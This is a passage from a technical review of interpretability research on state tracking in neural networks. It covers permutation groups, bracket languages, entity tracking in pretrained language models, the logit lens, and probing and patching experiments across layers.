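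### Learning a finer quotient

Some Transformers learned more than the abelianization. Zhang and Li trained three-layer models with different settings and limited the tokens to certain classes of elements. When they allowed only odd permutations on S4, one model learned the finer quotient, which has six classes of four elements each. It almost always identified the correct class up to position 20, and did so 72% of the time at position 100. Its accuracy within the class was 25.01%, about what random guessing would give.

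This quotient is not commutative, so the model had to use the order of its inputs, and shuffling them changed its answers. The restricted tokens may have encouraged it to learn more than parity. If every token is odd, the parity of the product depends only on the number of tokens, so parity is trivial to learn and carries no information about which tokens the model has read. Across seven groups, only 5 of 21 such runs stopped at an intermediate quotient like this one.

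### Recurrent networks learn other cosets

Two-layer LSTMs and GRUs with the same number of parameters usually went on to learn the full state. On D4, A4 and S4, all 36 did. Many learned the abelianization first, but they could also learn cosets that don't form a quotient group.

One LSTM learned S5 by locating the objects one after another. The table shows its accuracy at each stage before it learned the complete arrangement.

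| What the network knows | Arrangements left | Predicted accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of one object | 24 | 4.2% | 4.1–4.2% |
| Places of two objects | 6 | 16.7% | 16.4–17.0% |
| Places of three objects | 2 | 50% | 48.1–51.3% |

One of the three LSTMs never went through a stage where it had learned only parity. The other two LSTMs and all three GRUs learned parity first and then cosets of non-normal subgroups.

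All six recurrent networks in the main A5 experiments passed through a stage where they tracked the places of two of the five objects. A network that could learn only quotients would have no such intermediate stage, because A5 has no quotients between the trivial one and the full group. There are 20 possible pairs of places, and because the rearrangement must be even, each pair leaves three possibilities, which form a coset. The networks' accuracy was accordingly about one third. When they were wrong, their answer was still in the right coset 97% of the time on average, compared with 2 in 59 for random errors.

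These stages depend on the training settings. With a higher learning rate, three GRUs were still below 4% accuracy on A5 after 40,000 updates, and none went through a coset stage.

Zhang and Li also found the coset state inside the networks. They averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 cosets, using the first layer of the GRUs and the second layer of the LSTMs. In four of the six networks, the 20 averages lay in three dimensions, almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron.

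The group's algebra explains the shape. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form the group A5, and each corner stays in place under three of them, including the one that does nothing. Each corner therefore corresponds to a set of three group elements, and each new token rotates the corners among themselves. A5 needs at least three dimensions to act by rotations. The averages follow this pattern closely, but the hidden states for individual strings vary around them and rotate less precisely.

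To test whether the networks use these directions, Zhang and Li copied only the components along them from one string's run into another's at position 50. Over the next 50 positions, the six networks followed the copied coset, as updated by the second string's remaining tokens, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the time. Copying everything except those components left the original coset in place at least 89% of the time.

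The other two networks, both LSTMs, used seven dimensions. These split into a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part that mostly encodes the position of one object. Copying either part alone moved the answer to the new coset only 16% to 21% of the time, but copying both did so more than 99% of the time.

This difference between recurrent models and Transformers is consistent with the algebra at the start of this section. A recurrent layer updates its memory one token at a time, so it can track the right cosets of any subgroup. A Transformer that combines stretches of the string can track cosets only if the subgroup is normal, and one that only counts tokens can track at most the abelianization. In 7,430 checks on five four-layer Transformers learning S5, Zhang and Li never found cosets of a non-normal subgroup.

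The restriction is not absolute. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Recurrent Transformer* that an early layer in a standard Transformer can't use what a higher layer computed for the previous token. Zhang and Li made this possible by feeding the last layer's output at one position into the first layer at the next. With four rounds of feedback, one S4 model went through a stage with three cosets of eight arrangements each, which do not form a quotient group. The stage reappeared when they repeated the run with the same seed, but not with two other seeds. The feedback also adds computation, so recurrence may not be the only cause.

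### The choice of tokens

The results for 1/f come mostly from strings that use every element of the group as a token. Many experiments use only a few elements, called generators, whose products give all the others. With generators, the possible states and answers stay the same, but the model may be able to use shortcuts that a full set of tokens would rule out.

The three-layer Transformers that track D4 by counting quarter-turns and reflections use such a shortcut. It works because every token is either a quarter-turn or a reflection, so a token's position and the number of earlier quarter-turns determine how many reflections came before it.

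Adding a token that does nothing breaks this method, because the number of reflections can no longer be worked out from the position. Zhang and Li proved that a formula based on token counts and position-weighted sums exists for D4 only if the tokens come from at most two of the four classes of its abelianization. They then trained three new models on each set of tokens. Models trained on the turn and the reflection had an accuracy within the class of at least 99.97%. When "do nothing" was added, the models tracked only the first 23 to 26 tokens and were right half the time within the class after that.

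Training may not find a formula even when one exists. The standard four-layer models, trained with different settings, stayed near 50% accuracy within the class even when the only tokens were the turn and the reflection. Depth did help in a related setup, where models with about the same number of parameters reached 35% to 40% accuracy over 100 tokens with three layers and 78% to 88% with five. But extra layers never got the D4 models off the plateau when the tokens came from the whole group.

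Generators can also let a model learn order-dependent information that counting tokens does not provide. A state in the integer Heisenberg group consists of three integers, x, y and z. The tokens a and a⁻¹ raise and lower x by one, and b and b⁻¹ do the same to y. Each b also adds the current x to z, and each b⁻¹ subtracts it. The strings aab, aba and baa all end with x = 2 and y = 1, but z is 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The abelianization keeps x and y but not z, which depends on the order of the tokens.

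Four-layer Transformers got all three numbers right 98% of the time between positions 17 and 100. In the one model they checked after the first layer, Zhang and Li could already read the running x almost perfectly. When they shifted the first layer's activations in the direction associated with a larger x, the predicted z rose if the current token was b and fell if it was b⁻¹, as the update rule requires. So the models seem to compute a commutative part of the state early and use it to find the order-dependent part, much as the two-layer machine for S3 uses its sign. It is less clear where the models add up z. Copying the component of the second layer's output that seemed to hold the latest change in z had almost no effect on the answer.

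The choice of tokens may also help explain why Jiang's four-layer Transformers nearly learned S3, while Zhang and Li's learned only parity. Jiang used strings of 40 tokens, each either "swap" or "rotate", whereas Zhang and Li used strings of 100 tokens drawn from all six elements. The models and training settings also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Partial states in a layerwise profile

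Commutativity failed to explain why Jiang's tasks become readable in different layers, since Parity and S3 have similar profiles, but it predicts much better which part of a group's state a Transformer learns. These findings are compatible because a non-commutative task can have a commutative part that the model computes separately, and that part may become readable in an earlier layer than the rest.

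A probe for the full state is a poor way to detect a layer that encodes only part of it. If the group's n elements fall into m classes of equal size and the layer encodes only the class, a probe that guesses within the class has accuracy m/n, or (m − 1)/(n − 1) after correcting for chance.

| Group | What the layer holds | Classes | Chance-corrected score for the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Parity | 2 | 0.20 |
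| S3 | Place of one object | 3 | 0.40 |
| S4 | Parity | 2 | 0.04 |
| S4 | Six-class quotient | 6 | 0.22 |
| A5 | Places of two objects | 20 | 0.32 |
| S5 | Parity | 2 | 0.01 |

On S5, a layer could hold the parity perfectly at every position and still score 0.01, so the profile would make it look empty.

Researchers could avoid this by measuring a profile for each quotient as well as for the full state, and in recurrent networks for the other cosets too. Zhang and Li mostly tracked partial states during training, and a part that a network learns early doesn't necessarily appear in an early layer. The Heisenberg models and the early parity heads that Li and colleagues found suggest that parts learned early do sometimes appear in early layers. In the A5 networks, however, the coset state was in the first layer of the GRUs and the second layer of the LSTMs, so the same partial state can appear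 at different depths.

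## Counters and stacks in models of bracket languages

A model can track how many brackets are open without tracking their order, just as it can track the parity of a permutation without tracking the permutation itself. Several studies describe what they found in models of bracket languages as a stack. Whether "stack" is the right word depends partly on the language, because some bracket languages need only counters.

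### Brackets that may cross

Shuffle-k is the set of strings made by interleaving k balanced strings, each with its own type of bracket, so pairs of different types may cross. The string "([)]" belongs to Shuffle-2 because its round brackets balance and so do its square ones. It does not belong to Dyck-2, which requires the bracket opened last, here the square one, to close first.

| Token | Round open | Square open | Closing brackets allowed next in Shuffle-2 | In Dyck-2 |
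|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | round | round |
| [ | 1 | 1 | round or square | square |
| ) | 0 | 1 | square | string already invalid |
| ] | 0 | 0 | none | string already invalid |

Checking a Shuffle-k string takes k counters. An opening bracket adds 1 to the counter for its type, and a closing bracket subtracts 1. The string is valid if no counter ever falls below zero and all of them end at zero.

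Researchers usually train models on these languages to predict the set of legal next tokens. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses this task for Dyck strings because classifying strings as valid or invalid requires invalid examples that a model can't identify through shortcuts, and these are hard to design. In Shuffle-k, unlike in Dyck-k, a closing bracket is legal whenever the counter for its type is above zero, regardless of the order of the open brackets.

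### Probing and ablating the counters

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained Transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Each model had one layer, four attention heads, an embedding width of 32 and a hidden width of 64. They trained a separate probe for each bracket type to read its depth from the layer's output. The probes used 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens for training and 2,000 for validation.

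Even linear probes were accurate, while control probes trained on randomized depths did little better than guessing. The linear probes beat their controls by 48.8 percentage points on Dyck-1, 68.7 on one bracket type in Shuffle-2, 83.6 on one type in Shuffle-4 and 85.8 on one type in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because each depth changes less often when there are more types. The gap may also grow because each counter stays smaller in strings of the same length, leaving fewer depths to distinguish.

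They also tested the method on a Transformer that was compiled from a known program for Dyck-1 rather than trained, and the probes recovered the depth there too.

The paper calls these depths "stack representations" because one can describe Shuffle-k with k stacks, one per bracket type. But a stack that holds only one type of bracket is fully described by its height, so each stack is just a counter.

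Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether the output depends on these depths. The models had the same design and learned Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8 perfectly. Singh removed the hidden states' component along the direction to which a probe's weight matrix responds most strongly (its top singular vector). The share of strings predicted correctly at every position fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

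Whole-string accuracy exaggerates the damage at each position. A model that is right at 95% of positions, with independent errors, gets all 50 positions of a string right only 8% of the time. In Singh's experiment, accuracy by position fell much less than whole-string accuracy.

The models have only one layer, and Singh reran only the final output step on the altered hidden states. The result shows that this step uses something along the deleted direction, but not which layer computes depth. Singh also infers that no other encoding of depth compensates for the loss, but without a new probe on the altered states, we can't rule out a copy of the depth that the output step doesn't use. The deleted direction might also mainly separate zero from nonzero depths, since the output depends only on which counters are above zero.

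### A stack in a recurrent network

One counter per bracket type is not enough to track proper nesting. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much memory a recurrent network needs to predict legal brackets in Dyck-k when at most m brackets are open at once. A simple solution gives each possible stack its own memory unit, which takes about k^(m+1) units, or 10^20 for 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3.

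Their constructions divide the memory into m slots, one for each open bracket. In the first version, each slot holds k numbers, with a 1 marking the bracket's type and zeros elsewhere.

In a simple recurrent network, the top of the stack is always in the first slot, so an opening bracket has to shift every slot down by one and a closing bracket has to shift every slot up by one. The network multiplies its memory by the same matrix at every step, so the construction computes both shifts each time. The current token then adds a large negative number to the wrong result, so that the network's nonlinear function turns that result into zeros. Keeping space for both results takes 2mk units.

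An LSTM needs only half as many because its gates can select individual slots. It fills the slots from the bottom of the stack upward. For an opening bracket, the input gate lets the network write only to the first free slot. For a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last filled slot. The output gate then passes on only the top bracket.

| Token | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Passed to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
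| [ | [ | empty | [ |
| ( | [ | ( | ( |
| ) | [ | empty | [ |
| ] | empty | empty | nothing |

Encoding the k bracket types in binary shrinks the slots further, so the LSTM uses 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units in total for depth m. That is 150 units for 100,000 types and a depth of 3, and 20 units for two types and a depth of 10.

No recurrent network can solve this task with far fewer units. There are k^m different full stacks, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so each needs its own memory state. With d units of p bits each, the memory has 2^(dp) possible states, so d must be at least m log₂ k / p. Any recurrent network that solves the task perfectly must therefore hold the whole contents of the stack in some form, though not necessarily in slots.

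Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula on languages with 2 to 128 bracket types (k) and a maximum depth (m) of 3 or 5. After 20 million tokens of training, the error in predicting closing brackets was below 10⁻⁴, even on strings longer than any in training. For large k and m, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not simply memorized each stack.

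One recurrent layer is enough for all this, so the stack could in principle be present from the first layer. A probe of the hidden state might still miss most of it, because the LSTM construction keeps the full stack in cell memory. The hidden state passed to the output contains only the top bracket and, through the slot that bracket occupies, the depth.

### Looking up the top bracket

A Transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to store the whole stack at every position. In the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues, it looks up the top bracket by its depth instead. If u_i is the first layer's vector for the depth at position i, the second layer gives each earlier position j the score

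20D² (u_i · u_j) + 2o_j + j/n,

where D is the maximum depth, n is the string length, and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The product u_i · u_j is 1 when the depths match and falls short of 1 by more than 1/(10D²) when they don't. A mismatch therefore costs more than 2 points, and a closing bracket costs exactly 2. The last term is never more than 1, so it only decides between opening brackets at the right depth, in favour of the latest.

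With this method, each position stores about log₂ k numbers per layer regardless of nesting depth, but they need more precision as the string gets longer. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, a two-layer Transformer needed a width of 30 to exceed 95% accuracy on strings longer than those in training, while a one-layer LSTM needed a width of 50.

The same paper gives another construction with D + 1 layers. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and the two cancel if they form a pair. In "([()])", the inner round brackets cancel in the first layer, the square ones in the second and the outer round ones in the third. The last layer checks that nothing is left over. This method requires access to later tokens, so a model that predicts the next token can't use it unmodified. The layer where a pair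 becomes readable would also depend on how much nesting the pair contains, whereas in the two-layer construction every match becomes available in the second layer.

Sharma and colleagues tested which quantities two-layer Transformers use after training. Their main models learned strings with 20 bracket types and up to ten brackets open at once, and got 98.2% to 100% of closing brackets right when the matching bracket was at least ten positions back. In the models of width 64, the second layer's single attention head put at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack at a closing bracket.

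The researchers then blocked this one attention link in models trained on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types and a depth of 18. Long-distance accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. In a separate test, they copied hidden states from an intact run into a corrupted one. Copying them after the second attention layer restored every answer, but copying them before it restored almost none.

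Depth was also readable in these models, with a correlation of 0.67 between the probe's predictions and the true depth in the harder versions. Removing the probe's directions for depth from the hidden states did not lower accuracy in those versions. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the second attention layer, they found that the directions for depth and distance help to determine where it attends. This is consistent with the two-layer construction, in which the network needs depth to find the right bracket but not afterward.

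The same contrast appeared in a small test of subject-verb agreement in English sentences. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs.

### Different attention, same answers

Attention patterns alone can be misleading. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer Transformers on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All were at least 97% accurate, but most did not attend mainly to the top of the stack. Across 40 random starting points, the attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns do. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

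Wen and colleagues proved that the second layer can recover the stack while giving equal attention to every earlier token. If the first layer has found each bracket's type and depth, the second can add up a contribution from every bracket, arranged so that each closing bracket cancels its opening partner. After "[()", the round pair cancels, leaving only a square bracket at depth 1. The sum therefore contains the whole stack, and the small network after attention can pick out the top. Wen and colleagues call the requirement that matched pairs cancel the "balance condition". Models that came closer to meeting it tended to do better on longer strings, and adding a training penalty for violating it improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 tokens.

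This solution blurs the distinction between a stack and counters, because a counter for every combination of bracket type and depth can record the order of the brackets, which one counter per type can't.

They also showed that inspecting a single weight matrix can't generally reveal what a Transformer computes, because two networks that compute different functions can share that matrix.

Sharma and colleagues later partly addressed these concerns by blocking attention links and measuring the effect instead of only looking at the pattern. They also found much more regular attention, possibly because their task was harder. Two bracket types and four depths need only eight counters, which fit easily in a width of 50, while 20 types and ten depths need 200, more than the width of any of the later models. A single lookup takes much less room. Neither paper tests this explanation.

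### Grammars with several levels

Bracket languages have a simple context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of others. Starting from a single root symbol, the rules build a tree whose lowest level is the string. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained 12-layer Transformers on grammars with seven levels, where each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, producing strings of up to 729 tokens.

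These grammars are harder to parse than brackets because a short stretch of tokens can fit several rules. The standard method, dynamic programming, records which symbols could produce each stretch and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. A parser that used a single stack and followed one reading at a time would often have to backtrack.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer to identify the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. The probes could combine hidden states from the whole string. The table gives their accuracy at each level for the hardest of the main grammars. The levels are numbered here from just above the tokens to just below the root.

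| Level above the tokens | Standard GPT-2 design | With relative positions | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 97.5% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 44.6% |
| 4 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

Probes on all 12 layers could decode symbols nearer the root only in deeper layers. Lower levels were also learned first during training. In one run, accuracy after five epochs was 99.5% on the first level and 57.2% on the third. Third-level accuracy rose to 93.3% by epoch 100.

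The hidden state at a phrase's last token, or at a neighbouring position, was enough to identify the phrase's symbol. Attention also tended to link the ends of neighbouring phrases, as a network would need to do to combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence of something like dynamic programming, though they don't identify a particular algorithm. Wen's warning applies to their attention results because a Transformer that could only average over fixed-length windows learned the hard grammars better than the standard GPT-2 design, though not as well as a Transformer with relative positions.

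*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) points out that such studies leave open how training produces a parser. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* studies this question with a smaller grammar of three layers of rules. It found one prediction stage per layer when all strings had the same tree shape, but the pattern changed when there were 1,872 possible tree shapes.

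The tokens "abc" might form one phrase, or "bc" might be a phrase that follows an "a". The ideal method, the inside-outside algorithm, first works up the tree to find which symbols could produce each stretch of tokens. It then works back down, using the rest of the string to rule out false candidates.

In trained 6-layer and 12-layer networks, probes could read the most abstract of the tested symbols from about the middle layer onward, and the prediction of the last token improved over the second half of the network. Early in training, when the models used only the last few tokens, the prediction stopped improving after the first few layers.

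The symbol became readable about halfway up both networks, so doubling the number of layers moved it to a later layer. The number of steps in a computation therefore can't determine the layer by itself, although it may set a minimum. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss on the varied trees, even when made wider and trained longer, and the paper conjectures that four layers are the minimum.

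### A test for a stack

A test can distinguish a stack from one counter per bracket type only if it compares prefixes with the same counts but different stacks, as Jiang's matched strings do. The experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Singh support only counters, because Shuffle-k never requires a model to distinguish such prefixes. Jiang's models trained on depth failed the matched test, while those trained on the type of the top bracket passed it. Sharma and colleagues' experiment blocking attention links adds evidence that a Transformer uses the top bracket to choose its answer. Neither result shows that the model keeps the rest of the stack at the current position, since it could look up the next bracket when needed. But for recurrent networks that solve bounded Dyck, the memory bound of Hewitt and colleagues implies that the full contents of the stack are present.

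For a Transformer, a stricter test would edit the hidden state at one position to change the second bracket from the top of the stack, leave all earlier tokens unchanged, and then close the top bracket. If the next prediction matched the changed bracket, the model would be carrying the stack forward. If it matched the original string, the model would be recomputing the bracket from the earlier tokens.

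## Entity tracking and relational reasoning in pretrained language models

Researchers who train a small network on permutations or brackets control all of its inputs and target outputs. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where sentences describe state changes involving objects, places and people, and they are not explicitly trained to report the state after each change. The layerwise patterns found in small networks may therefore not carry over to large language models.

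*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests entity tracking with short passages about objects in boxes, adapted from a dataset by Kim and Schuster. Each passage lists the contents of seven boxes, then puts, removes or moves objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". There are 100 possible objects, and a box holds at most three. The main models were CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, both pretrained Transformers with no further training on the task.

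### A box whose contents change twice

Suppose a passage describes seven boxes with one object in each, including a peach in Box 1. It continues, "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1."

| Stage | Peach in Box 1 | Watch in Box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no |
| After the first change | yes | yes |
| After the second change | no | yes |

A model could update its record of all seven boxes as it processes the text, so that the last token holds the whole scene regardless of the question. Or it could collect only the information about Box 1 once the question appears. In that case, it could apply the two changes one after the other, in successive layers at the last token, or combine them in parallel.

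To distinguish between these last two possibilities, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the last token for both the earlier and final contents of the box. If the model applies the changes one after another, probe accuracy should peak in an early layer for the starting contents, in a later layer for "peach and watch", and in a still later layer for "watch". If it combines the changes in parallel, accuracy should peak in about the same layers for all three, but be lower for the earlier contents.

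The earlier contents will be partly readable in either case because they overlap with the final ones. The example mentions eight objects, and six of them are never in Box 1. A probe that always predicted the final contents would be correct for seven of the eight objects after the first change and for six at the start. The layer where accuracy peaks is therefore more informative than the peak accuracy.

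### What the probes found

In CodeLlama, probes at the last token predicted which box held each mentioned object with accuracy below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Llama showed the same contrast, so neither model gathers the locations of all the objects at the last token.

The probes for earlier contents peaked in about the same layers as those for the final contents. This held in both models and for passages with different numbers of changes to the box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models process the changes in parallel.

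The result is good evidence against the model applying one change per layer, but it doesn't rule out the associative scan that Li and colleagues found in models trained on permutations. A scan could merge the two changes into "replace the peach with the watch" before applying them, and so never compute "peach and watch", the state the probe tests for.

The models might also have recorded each box's contents earlier in the text, at the sentence that last changed them. Tang and colleagues looked for such records at the box number in each operation. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the last token of the passage, these figures were 63% and 57%. However, this test used only the last layer. Later tokens in a Transformer cannot attend to that layer's hidden states, so any record the model uses later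 would have to be in a lower layer.

The probes for earlier contents also cover only passages that the models answered correctly, with no instructions or worked examples in the prompt. After two changes to the box, Llama named the exact contents 56.3% of the time without instructions or examples and 73.7% of the time with two worked examples. CodeLlama's accuracy without examples was 28.5%, even with empty boxes excluded. The probing results may not apply to passages the models get wrong.

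### Why the boxes may not need successive updates

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those trained on permutations because every operation names the object it affects. The algebra of the task supports this. Each operation puts a given object in a named box, removes it or leaves it where it is, so the object's location is a reset memory, like the carry in addition. The most recent sentence about the object determines its location, and a Transformer can look up that sentence with attention, however many changes came before.

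An instruction to swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2 would be different, because its effect depends on what the boxes already contain. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels along these lines, using assignments to variables in a program:

| Level | Example of an update | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | x is 4 from now on | memories that can change only once |
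| Overwrite | x becomes 4, later 2 | reset memories |
| Change by own value | x becomes x + 5, modulo some number | resets and counters |
| Copy or swap | x and y exchange values | any finite system, including groups that do not split |

Tang's box task requires only overwriting. Parity and S3 belong to the third level, and S5 to the fourth. We would therefore expect the parallel pattern in the box experiments if the number of steps in a computation helps determine its depth. The experiments don't show how the same models would handle a task that requires them to use the order.

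CodeLlama does retrieve an object's name in stages across its layers. When an operation puts an object in a box, attention heads in the middle layers pass the object's position in the text to the last token, and later heads use that position to copy the object's name. Position information is concentrated around layers 15 to 25 and the object's identity around layers 30 to 40. A model would need these stages even if nothing had changed since the opening description.

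CodeLlama handles removal less reliably. It marks the removed object with what Tang and colleagues call a "remove tag", which makes the model less likely to name that object whichever box it is asked about. Probes could detect the tag at both the object's name and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. Erasing the probe's directions at the object's name in the early layers made the model name the object again, but erasing them at the box number did not.

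This mechanism predicts specific mistakes, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 passages to test each one. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Passage | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes an object from one of two boxes that contain it | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

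In the third kind of passage, the answer depends on the order of the two operations, and Llama, the larger model, almost always gets it right. It must therefore use the order of events, though it does not seem to apply one event per layer. It could answer correctly just by letting the most recent mention override the earlier one.

### Where in the text the state is kept

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found signs that models carry a state forward as they read. The experiment had six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count identical items. At the last token of the prompt, a linear readout gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in early layers, and was 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate by the last layer.

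Shifting the last token's hidden state along the readout's count direction had almost no effect on the answer. The same shift at every item's position, from the middle layers on, changed the answer in three of the six models. Dai and Fan also replaced the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items, from about layer 8 up, with those from a sequence of a different length. When more items followed, gpt-oss-20b continued counting from exactly the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases, and gemma-4-26b did so in 9 of 20. The hidden states of the most recent items therefore seem to carry a running total.

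They then applied the same replacement to stories in which objects change places twice. In gemma-4-26b, the answers moved toward the other story's outcome in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% under a sham edit. The effect is modest and comes from one model, but it is notable because swaps, unlike Tang's operations, depend on the existing state. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it reread the story and undid the replacement's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

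Information also moves between tokens, so there is often no single layer that encodes a given structure. In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it reads "Russia" and answers "Moscow". Replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with the corresponding one from a prompt about Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo" if the replacement is made at layer 21 or earlier. From layer 22 on, the answer stays "Moscow" because later tokens already carry information about the country. A researcher who made replacements only at the country's name would wrongly conclude that the country stops affecting the answer after layer 21.

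One token can also hold facts about two entities. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and probed layer 45 of 64. The tokens describing one character also encoded the previous character's trait, in largely separate directions. The model used this second copy to answer questions about neighbours, such as who came after Alice, but not to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, although the copy contained the answer. Whether a model uses a fact that a probe can read can thus depend on the question, even when the layer and text are the same.

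### The logit lens

Probes need training at every layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead applies the model's own output step to an earlier hidden state:

p_l = softmax(W_U LN(h_l)).

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, LN is the model's final normalization, and W_U is the matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The result shows which word the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Each Transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the lens in effect sets all later additions to zero.

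The weakness of the logit lens is that an earlier layer may store the answer in a form that the output step can't read. Suppose the output step reads only the first coordinate of the hidden state. Layer 3 computes the answer and stores it in the second coordinate, and layer 12 moves it to the first. A linear probe would find the answer from layer 3 on, but the logit lens wouldn't show it until layer 12. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output.

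In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the plain logit lens to measure how close each layer's representation is to a form that the model can output. An answer that appears late in their results may therefore have been computed late, or computed earlier and converted to that form late.

### Do longer chains of relations use more layers?

Curth and colleagues were responding to two studies from 2025 that found little evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the second half of a model's layers changes the hidden state much less than the first half does, and that skipping later layers does less damage. They found no evidence that later layers combine partial results in questions that need several steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no systematic change in the use of depth with model size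 or problem difficulty. Both studies averaged their measurements over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a difference at the token where the result is determined.

The new study used family stories that need a one-word answer. In one story, Michael has a son named John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". The stories chain 2 to 10 relations, with 100 test stories for each length and 14 possible answers. The pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

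In every model, family words began to appear in the logit lens about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In some of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains. This is some evidence that larger models use more depth for longer chains, though the amount of text also varies with chain length.

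The answer format also affects the last layers. On chains of ten relations, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in its middle layers but fell to 10% at the end, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because its later training taught it to expect a different prompt format.

They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories in two ways. One group could change all its weights. The other used LoRA, a method that here made only small, low-rank changes to the attention weights. Both groups learned the task, but their profiles differed:

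| | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Family words first appear | much earlier than before training, especially in larger models | at about the same depth as before |
| Accuracy on longer chains | rises in later layers, especially in larger models | rises at about the same depth as on short chains |
| Chains of 11 to 15 relations | accuracy falls | accuracy holds |
| General language ability | lost | kept |

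The task, architecture and training stories are the same in both columns, so task structure can't explain the difference. A network that has to remain a working language model may have fewer layers available for a new task. The LoRA models also handled longer chains better without using the later layers for them, so a profile that shifts with difficulty doesn't indicate a more general solution.

Curth and colleagues also patched hidden states after changing one relation in a story. In longer stories, information about the relation usually spread to later tokens in earlier layers. In the fine-tuned models, mixing between tokens took more layers for longer chains, starting earlier and finishing later.

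The stories in this experiment make it hard to attribute the effect to extra reasoning. They originally contained only brothers and sisters, and the change introduced one parent, uncle or aunt, which made "uncle" or "aunt" the right answer. A model could therefore answer by checking whether the chain contained any relation other than sibling, which takes no more successive steps for ten relations than for two. In a repeat with more varied families, the pretrained models again spread information earlier in longer stories, but the information no longer reached the last token earlier.

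### Retrieval in Transformers, state-space models and hybrids

Model families are also hard to compare because pretrained models rarely share the same training data. Hoang and colleagues included four models of similar size that were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer. One is a hybrid that combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers.

The first task was to find one of 35 key-value pairs, and the second was to find which of 13 documents answers a question. A probe at the last token of the prompt had to identify the answer's location. Chance accuracy is 9.1% for the pairs and 14.3% for the documents.

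| Model | Pairs: best layer | Pairs: last layer | Documents: best layer | Documents: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.8% (15 of 32) | 85.9% | 63.9% (11 of 32) | 45.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 70.7% (41 of 64) | 47.1% | 46.5% (36 of 64) | 32.8% |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | 79.8% (26 of 64) | 55.1% | 44.6% (10 of 64) | 30.0% |
| Hybrid, 2.7B | 99.9% (37 of 64) | 90.8% | 58.8% (38 of 64) | 39.4% |

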